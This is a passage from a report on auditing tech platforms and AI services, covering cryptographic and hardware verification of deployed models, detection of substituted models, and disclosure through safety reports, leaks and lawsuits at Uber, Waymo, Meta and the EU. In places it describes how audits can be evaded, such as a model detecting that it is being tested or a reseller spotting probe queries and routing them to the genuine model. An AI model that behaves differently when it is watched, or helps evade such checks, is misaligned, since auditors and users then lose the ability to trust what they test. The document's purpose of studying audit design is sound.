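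The company also still knows the 2,000 candidates. It could answer all of them with a fairer model than its customers get, and an auditor could detect this only by using check queries taken from the real service. Running the model on encrypted questions would remove the need for a shared list, but Godinot and colleagues regard this as too slow and restrictive in practice. Their own protocol needs a regulator with the power to impose it, so it wouldn't help a researcher with a test account.

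### A safety score that is harder to game

A company that can't identify the test cases may still know how the auditor will score them. The platform in Burnat and Davidson's simulation exploited this by recommending whichever version of a harmful post scored lowest. Their remedy gives every version the highest score in its group, and it requires the auditor to publish the groups of equivalent versions in advance. One of their sample groups is four short sentences that express hatred of women with different verbs.

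This puts a ceiling on harm. Let *H* be the share of recommendations that are harmful, *M* the platform's average score, and α the lowest score that any harmful version can receive. The harmful recommendations alone contribute at least α × *H* to the average, so

*H* ≤ *M* / α

The simulation has three harmful items:

| Harmful item | Score of the original | Score of the altered version | Score of both after the remedy |
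|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Suppose the regulator allows an average score of 0.20. Under the original scoring, α is 0.10, so the ceiling is 0.20 / 0.10 = 2.0, or 200% of recommendations, which is no limit at all. With the remedy, α is 0.85 and the ceiling is 23.5%. The platform's most profitable choice then contained 7.4% harmful posts and brought it 18% less benefit than under the original scoring, so a real platform would have a reason to oppose the change.

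Giving each version its group's average score would also stop the platform from gaining by swapping versions. But α would then be only 0.475, and the ceiling would rise to 0.42.

The ceiling holds only if the scoring software recognises at least one version of every harmful item. If every version of some new scam scores 0.05 or less, the ceiling goes back to 400% or more. Burnat and Davidson recommend leaving such groups of versions out of the guarantee and reporting them separately. The remedy also doesn't cover versions that nobody has listed, such as a new caption for an old video.

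Mistakes in the groups or the labels can also weaken an audit, even when the average error rate is low. If 2% of the posts labelled harmless are really harmful, a platform that finds out which ones they are could recommend only those. All the scores in the simulation are invented, so nobody yet knows how high α would be on a real platform.

### Whether the tested system is the one in use

A company could answer every question honestly and still give its users a different system from the one auditors tested. The difference may be innocent, such as an update or a cheaper compressed version. A model may also detect that it is being tested without the company's help, which *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) tries to prevent by making tests look more like ordinary use. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends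 that companies record which approved version went into which product, along with its instructions, settings and safety filters. These details matter because the same model can behave very differently with different instructions. But the company writes the record, so outsiders still have to trust the company.

Cryptography can replace some of that trust. The simplest tool is a commitment, in which the company publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights. Nobody can work out the weights from a well-designed hash, and changing even one weight produces a different code. If the company later shows a regulator a model, the regulator can check whether it is the one the company committed to, but the hash alone doesn't show which model is running.

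| Method | What it can establish | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model hasn't changed since the company published its hash | A company willing to publish the hash |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model really produced a given result | A lot of computing by the company |
| Secure hardware | The audited model produced a given result or reply | Trust in the chip maker |
| Statistical test | A service's answers differ from those of the claimed model | A trustworthy copy of the model for comparison |

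### Proofs that keep the model secret

With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can show that it ran an agreed calculation on its committed weights without revealing them. If it used other weights or another calculation, it would have a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built ZkAudit on this idea. The company first commits to its training data and weights, and proves that it got those weights by training on that data. An outsider can then propose a calculation, and the company returns the result with a proof that it did the calculation correctly. Costs varied greatly across their experiments.

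| Question | Model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| How high does one item rank for a user, to within 5 percentage points? | Film recommender | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 percentage point | Film recommender | $10.59 |
| Do the training images resemble a copyright holder's work? | Flower classifier | $108 |
| How would recommendations change with different inputs or settings? | Film recommender | $8,456 |

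Answering the first question could reveal whether a platform is secretly pushing down someone's posts. The price in the second row is higher because five times the precision took 25 times as many samples. The last audit was so expensive because it needed proofs of two complete training runs.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the $8,456 with the average of $13 million for a financial audit of a large American company. The comparison is too generous, because their recommender ranks 3,706 films and a social network's model is far larger. But the approach suits a company like X, which published its code and withheld its weights. X could prove how a paid checkmark changes a post's score and still keep the weights secret, though it would have to reveal the model's architecture, which ZkAudit doesn't hide.

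Proving how a large language model was trained remains impractical. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in *zkLLMPoT* by proving only how the finished model performs on a test. The company commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the company can't adjust the model to suit them.

Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof would take 41 to 59 seconds to produce for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. An auditor could check it in under half a second. They added up timings for separate parts of the calculation, using made-up numbers as input, so a complete proof for a real model may take longer. Each proof covers 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. At 131 seconds each, 400 test questions of that length would take nearly 15 hours on one graphics processor.

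That would be acceptable for a yearly audit, but not for a service that answers millions of people a day. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) similarly recommends full proofs for audits on demand, and spot checks or secure hardware for continuous traffic. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), such proofs still require too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters.

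This kind of proof also applies to a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, and it doesn't show that users get the committed model. Liang and colleagues warn against reading a certificate as a broader guarantee of safety.

### Secure hardware

Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose memory even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter. The chip can sign a statement about which software it has loaded, using a key that nobody can extract. Anyone can check the signature from a distance, which is called remote attestation.

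Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a secure chip to connect an audit to the service that people later use. The company loads its encrypted model into the chip, and the auditor loads an encrypted test. Neither side can see what the other has loaded, so the company can't prepare for the questions. The chip runs the test and signs the score along with hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. When the service launches, the company again runs the model in a secure chip, which signs every reply. A user can then confirm that a reply came from the model that received the published score.

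Zero-knowledge proofs could also provide this assurance for each reply, but they would cost much more. Secure hardware is expensive too. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, on secure hardware at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same work cost $2.61 on a similar processor without the protection and $0.12 on a graphics processor. At these prices, the secure version costs about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. Their summary gives the figure as 21.7 times, which is the ratio for the unprotected processor. The secure version was also slow, producing fewer than two tokens a second. They expect graphics processors with built-in protection to reduce the extra cost to as little as five times.

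Everyone involved has to trust the chip maker, which was Amazon in this experiment. Researchers have found several ways to attack such chips, and one successful attack could leak the model and the secret test questions. Running the audit on chips from several makers would make the result harder to fake, but it would also give attackers more ways to steal the model and the questions.

### Detecting a substitute from outside

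Customers don't need the company's help to check whether they are getting the model they paid for. Many people buy access to AI models through resellers, who can charge for an expensive model while supplying a cheap one.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit based on how poorly models choose at random. When asked to pick a number or a colour, each model gives certain answers more often than others. The customer asks five such questions, using 250 requests in total, and compares the answers with those from the model's official service. One audit costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. The method had a high detection rate across 240 pairings of 16 models.

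However, a reseller could easily recognise a customer who keeps asking for a random colour, and send just those requests to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) had already raised this danger for tests that rely on special questions. Ordinary questions are harder to recognise. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, uses real conversations, programming tasks and mathematics problems. The auditor runs a copy of the claimed model and calculates how surprising each of the reseller's replies would be if that model had written it:

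*z* = (surprise of the reply − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The auditor first adjusts for how much randomness the reseller seems to use, then counts the replies with a *z* above 3. An unusually high count suggests that another model wrote some of the replies. In simulated audits of 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents in fees, one reply in ten came from a substitute. The test caught the reseller at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It wrongly flagged honest services no more than 6.9% of the time.

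A clean result can be weak evidence. With default settings, *API-TAIL* detected an older Qwen model from one provider 69% of the time. When the same model came from its developer's own platform, the test never detected it when it supplied one reply in ten, and detected it only 7% of the time when it supplied one in four.

Honest changes can also lead auditors to accuse a provider wrongly. Providers of AI coding assistants may switch off a model's reasoning or add instructions, which can alter its behaviour more than some substitutions do. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited honest services that used one Qwen model. When they compared the services against a single standard setting, they wrongly accused them in 68.6% of audits. The rate fell to 1.4% when they made every permitted setting part of the claim and accused a service only if none of the settings could explain its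 behaviour.

More testing doesn't help if the comparison is wrong. With a single standard setting, the average rate of false accusations rose from 24% to 37% when Lu and colleagues quadrupled the number of tasks, because a larger sample also detects harmless differences more reliably. A company that claims to offer "the model we audited" should therefore list the settings its claim covers. A long list protects the company from false accusations but also gives it more room to change what users get.

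These tests work better against resellers than against the companies that develop the models. *API-TAIL* needs the model's weights, which companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish for their leading models. Miao and colleagues need a trusted official service for comparison, so if the official service itself switches models, there is nothing to compare it with. An auditor could create a comparison by recording the model's answers during the audit and asking the public service the same questions after launch. This would cost very little, and any difference would at least give the auditor a reason to ask the company what had changed.

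### Correct calculations on false data

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit can't detect data that someone manipulated before the company committed to it. Secure hardware has the same limitation, because a chip signs whatever result follows from the data it receives.

Lyft, for example, could commit to a ledger of all its trips and prove that its own fee stayed below 30% of what passengers paid. The proof would still pass if Lyft had recorded part of its fee as insurance. Drivers and passengers could check their own trips against the commitment, so inventing fares would be risky. But they don't see Lyft's insurance bills, and checking those would require the insurer's records.

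A proof also leaves the choice of measure to whoever designed the calculation. A ride-hailing platform could prove its average cut per trip even when its share of all the money is higher. Meta could prove that it calculated its bullying rate correctly, but the rate would still omit cases that Meta's definition doesn't cover.

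## Required disclosure, leaks and court records

Even a perfect proof relies on records the company made. The public sometimes sees those records because the company chooses to publish them, a law requires it to, or a leak or lawsuit exposes them. What they can prove depends a good deal on who selected them.

| Route | Who decides what comes out | What it is best for checking |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary report | The company | Trends in the categories that the company chose |
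| Mandatory incident reports | The regulator | How often a defined event happens, if the amount of use is known |
| Standardised database | The regulator designs the form and platforms fill it in | What kinds of decisions platforms say they make |
| Leak or lawsuit | An employee, journalist, lawyer or judge | What the company knew, and when |

### Uber's counts of sexual assault

Uber has published three safety reports on its American trips from 2017 to 2022, which together count 12,522 reports of serious sexual assault. *Uber's Festering Sexual Assault Problem* (Steel, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on sealed court records, revealed that 400,181 trips in those years had led to a report of sexual assault or sexual misconduct, about 32 times the number in Uber's safety reports.

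Both numbers can be right, because they count different things. Uber sorts reports into 21 categories and publishes five, which include rape and forced kissing. The other 16 include masturbation, threats of sexual violence, flirting and staring. RALIANCE, an American organisation that created the categories, audited how Uber and Lyft had classified the cases they published, according to *Rideshare and Taxi Safety* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. That audit supports the figure of 12,522 but did not cover the other 16 categories.

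Hannah Nilles, Uber's head of safety for the Americas, gives the company's explanation in *Uber's record on safety is clear* (2025). She writes that the five categories are the least subjective, and that Uber hasn't audited most of the other reports, some of which come from people seeking refunds. She told the Times that about 75% of the 400,181 reports were "less serious", such as comments on someone's appearance. But the remaining quarter is about 100,000 reports, eight times the published number. Some may be mistaken or false. Uber hasn't published how many fall into each category, so outsiders can't tell what most of them describe.

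Lyft's figures give some idea. Lyft used to publish the same five categories, but in May 2026 Lyft (2026) released counts for all of them. Its percentages imply about 538 million rides in 2022, which gives three very different rates for the same year:

| What counts | Reports in 2022 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The five published categories | 1,038 | 1 in 518,000 rides |
| All the specified categories of sexual assault | 5,257 | 1 in 102,000 rides |
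| All sexual assault and misconduct | 47,000 | 1 in 11,400 rides |

The five categories covered only a fifth of what the classification defines as sexual assault. Most of the rest was unwanted touching of a "non-sexual body part". Lyft also received 2,179 reports of masturbation or indecent exposure, twice as many as in all five published categories combined. But the largest category was flirting, with 12,486 reports, so Nilles has a point that the overall total combines very different events.

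Uber's rates vary in the same way. Across 6.3 billion trips, it received one report of any kind for every 16,000 trips, and one in the five categories for every 500,000. Nilles also gives a rate of 1 in 5 million for "the most serious reports". That implies about 1,260 reports, a tenth of the 12,522 in the five categories, so she must mean a narrower group, although she also calls the five categories the most serious. The Times' figure of a report almost every eight minutes doesn't account for the number of trips. Uber handled about 2,000 trips a minute, so the figure is equivalent to one report for every 16,000 trips, though it sounds more alarming.

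An average over all trips is also a poor guide to the risk of a particular trip. According to Steel, Uber found that attacks typically happened late at night and at weekends, after a pickup near a bar. Uber left these patterns out of its reports. An internal presentation had included a warning that publishing trends by day and time could mean fewer users at busy times. Nilles says the company feared that people would drive drunk or walk home unsafely instead.

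The court records are most useful where they describe tests that outsiders can't run. According to Steel, Uber found that matching female drivers with female passengers made rides much safer for both, but it delayed introducing the option in the United States, partly because it feared discrimination lawsuits. It announced a pilot there in July 2025. Uber also developed software that predicts which pairings of driver and passenger are risky. In a 2018 test in Los Angeles, the software correctly anticipated 15% of sexual assaults, though that doesn't show how many it could prevent. Nilles credits the software with cutting the rate of reported assault and misconduct by 10%, but she doesn't describe the comparison behind that figure.

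No federal law requires ride-hailing companies to report assaults. When GAO asked for figures for 2023 to 2025, Uber, Lyft and a smaller company, HopSkipDrive, declined to provide anything they hadn't published. Uber said it would publish its next report by the end of 2026. It expects the rate of "critical sexual assaults" from 2023 onwards to be lower than in 2017. This is a weak promise, because Uber had already reported a 44% fall in the rate of serious sexual assault between 2017 and 2022. If "critical" covers the same categories, the rate could rise by more than three-quarters from its 2022 level and still be lower than in 2017.

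### What the Uber trials decided

In February 2026 a federal jury in Phoenix ordered Uber to pay $8.5 million to a woman who said her driver had raped her. *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million after being found liable* (Grantham-Philips and Golden, 2026) reports that the jury held Uber responsible because the driver was its "apparent agent", meaning that he seemed to be acting for the company. The jury didn't find that Uber had been negligent or that its safety systems were defective. Uber said it would appeal, but also claimed that the verdict showed it had acted responsibly. Insurance Journal's *Uber Jury Awards $8.5 Million Damages in Sexual Assault Case* (2026) counted almost 3,000 similar lawsuits against Uber by passengers. Uber won a similar case in a California state court in 2025.

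In April, a second federal jury found against Uber, in a Charlotte case that Uber had picked (The New York Times, *Second Jury Finds Uber Responsible for Sexual Assault by a Driver*, 2026). The damages were only $5,000 (Verus, *Updates From the Consolidated MDL*, 2026).

Each verdict concerns one passenger's case, and neither federal jury's decision settles whether Uber's safety reports gave a fair picture. A lawsuit that three pension funds filed in July 2026 addresses that question more directly. It alleges that Uber executives deliberately minimised the number of reports, partly to earn bonuses tied to safety (Jezebel's *New Lawsuit Accuses Uber of Deliberately Downplaying Its Sexual Assault Problem*). For now this is only an allegation, and companies can settle before a trial brings out more evidence, as Uber did in the third federal test case, just before opening statements (Law360's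 *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial*).

### Crash reports for driverless cars

A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee that the public will see the reports. Ride-hailing companies have had to file annual reports with California's regulator since 2014, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's transport authority. The reports cover collisions, assaults and other matters. But San Francisco Public Press' *Local Planners Say State Failed to Track Safety Incidents* reports that the regulator had let Uber and Lyft use varying definitions of sexual assault since at least 2017, which makes their numbers hard to compare.

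In August 2025 the regulator voted to release safety data, but it still hadn't done so the following June (Rosenfeld, 2026, *California Regulators Voted to Release Ride-Hailing Safety Reports. Then They Didn’t*). A local transport leader renewed the demand in October (Rosenfeld, 2026, *SF Officials Call on State Agency to Release Uber, Lyft Assault Data*).

The US federal rules for driverless cars work much better. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required operators to report crashes, including every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag. NHTSA publishes the reports, and Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, uses them to support its claim that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

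Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or about 182 in total, whoever was at fault. The comparable human rate was 3.77, which would have meant about 1,023 crashes over the same distance. The reduction is therefore

1 − 0.67 / 3.77 = 82%

The human crash rate starts from police crash records for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo then raises the rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to police. It also gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, because crash rates differ within a county.

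Without the first adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. The adjustment is reasonable, because Waymo has to report crashes that human drivers often don't. But it uses a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between places. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment for crashes in which an airbag deploys, and the reduction in those crashes is also 82%, so the adjustment can't explain most of the result.

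San Francisco has a large influence on the total. The city's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles. The San Francisco area accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but about 59% of the injury crashes the company says its cars avoided. In Los Angeles the reduction was 65%, so the overall reduction would shrink if Waymo shifted its driving there, even if its cars drove just as safely.

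Outsiders can recompute most of this from files that Waymo publishes:

| Part of the calculation | Where it comes from | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's injury crashes | Waymo's reports to NHTSA | Each crash, using the number of the federal report |
| Waymo's mileage | Waymo | The addition, but not the miles themselves |
| Human crashes and mileage | State records | The original data and the calculation |
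| Unreported human crashes | A national estimate | How the result changes with a different estimate |
| Adjustment for location | State records and Waymo's mileage by area | The calculation, but not Waymo's mileage |

Readers mainly have to trust Waymo's mileage figure, but only a very large error in it would overturn the result. With 182 injury crashes, Waymo would match the human rate only if its cars had driven about 48 million miles instead of 271 million. Waymo could also have failed to report crashes, though NHTSA can investigate inconsistencies, and an injured person has good reason to complain. Waymo (2025) publishes release notes that record changes in its data and methods, so readers can more easily tell when a trend reflects a new calculation.

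The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a passenger can't infer from the 82% how Waymo compares with a sober professional in a new car. Waymo would like to compare itself with taxis and human ride-hailing drivers, but says there are no suitable public data on their crashes and mileage. The benchmark also doesn't match Waymo's driving in every condition, such as the time of day. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete.

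Other operators make checking harder. Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for parts of a crash report, including the description of what happened, and it published Tesla's reports from that year with the descriptions blacked out. Readers could still count the crashes and see how badly anyone was hurt, but without the descriptions they couldn't judge whether the software had made a mistake.

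### The EU's database of moderation decisions

Under the DSA, a platform that removes or restricts a user's post must give the user a statement of reasons. All but the smallest online platforms must also send these statements to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. Each entry uses a standard form that records the type of restriction, the grounds for it, and whether the platform used automation.

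The common form makes platforms look more comparable than they are. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, examined all 353 million entries that the eight largest social networks submitted in the first 100 days. They found many inconsistencies between the entries and the platforms' own transparency reports, most of all for X. They also found that the form didn't always suit the decisions platforms had to report. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, studied 131 million entries from November 2023 and concluded that the form left platforms a lot of discretion over what to disclose. Both studies cover the first months, so they are weak evidence about the quality of more recent entries.

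Even consistent entries can't show whether the decisions were right, because the database doesn't include the posts themselves. Suppose two platforms each remove 1,000 posts as hate speech, and one of them is wrong about 300. Both could submit 1,000 complete and consistent entries. The database also leaves out harmful posts that a platform never acted on, so researchers can't use it to calculate prevalence. A platform that doubles its removals may have more harmful content, better detection or a stricter rule.

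To measure accuracy, an auditor would need a random sample of the posts the entries refer to, and reviewers who don't know what the platform decided. To find out what the platform missed, the auditor would also need a sample of the posts the platform left up. The database could help draw the first sample, but the auditor would still have to get the posts from the platform.

### Meta's estimates of scam advertising

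Leaks can reveal what a company measures but doesn't publish. A November 2025 Reuters story, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, described internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta estimated in another document that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, and in a third that it earned about $7 billion a year from ads of this kind.

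The $16 billion, about a tenth of Meta's revenue, includes ads for things like illegal gambling and banned medical products. The $7 billion covers only ads with clear signs of fraud and comes to about 4.4% of revenue. The documents therefore don't support the claim that a tenth of Meta's revenue comes from scams.

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that the documents "present a selective view". He said the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and that Meta had later arrived at a lower figure, which he declined to give. His first objection applies to any leak, since readers can't see documents that weren't leaked or quoted. The second could well be true, but only Meta can show it. But managers used the estimate to set targets of cutting the share to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026, so they presumably thought it good enough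 for planning.

Some of the documents are informative even if the estimate was too high. Police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its rules. The others violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". The police had picked the examples, so 23% can't be applied to all scams. But a prevalence figure based on Meta's rules would have left out more than three-quarters of these examples.

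The documents also describe a special team that cut the share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue coming from scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. The fall and later rise together are better evidence that the team made a difference than the fall alone, but Meta also lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies around the same time, so the team's own effect is uncertain. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

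A leaked rule is easier to interpret than a leaked estimate. Online Journalism Awards' *Meta's Secrets to Success* describes another Reuters story, about guidelines for Meta's chatbots that allowed romantic conversations with children. The wording of the guidelines shows what the company permitted on paper. Meta said the examples were mistakes and that it had removed them. To find out how often chatbots behaved this way, someone would still have to test them or examine the logs.

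### Evidence that arrives late

Lawsuits over harm to young people, some of which went to trial in 2026, have also revealed unpublished research by Meta. In November 2025 Reuters reported on a court filing by American school districts about a 2020 Meta study called Project Mercury. According to internal documents cited in the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project. The company said it did so because the method was flawed, and it accused the plaintiffs of relying on "cherry-picked quotes".

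That accusation is a reason to read the whole study rather than dismiss it. Participants who know they have given up Facebook may expect to feel better and answer accordingly, so the method could have had a weakness, but readers need the full design and results to judge whether it did. In court filings, each side quotes the parts that help its case. Courts can order companies to hand over complete documents, but often keep them sealed.

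Good evidence tends to arrive too late to protect the people it concerns. The Times published Uber's totals in August 2025, between two and a half and eight and a half years after the trips they covered. Investigators also can't arrange for a leak to answer a particular question. The Japanese regulators who searched Meta's Ad Library had no way to know that they needed the documents describing how Meta had prepared for their searches.

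Whistleblower laws make disclosure somewhat less dependent on luck. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of pages of internal research to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Wall Street Journal in 2021. American law forbids companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected securities violations to the SEC, and the agency can pay whistleblowers part of any large penalty. These rules help when a company has misled investors, but they may not cover a safety failure that misled nobody. California's SB 53 also protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks.

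The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws to their employer or to the authorities. It protects those who go public mainly when earlier reports have led to no action or when the danger is imminent. An employee who takes documents straight to a journalist may therefore have little protection under the directive, even though journalists broke the stories about Uber's reports and Meta's scam ads.
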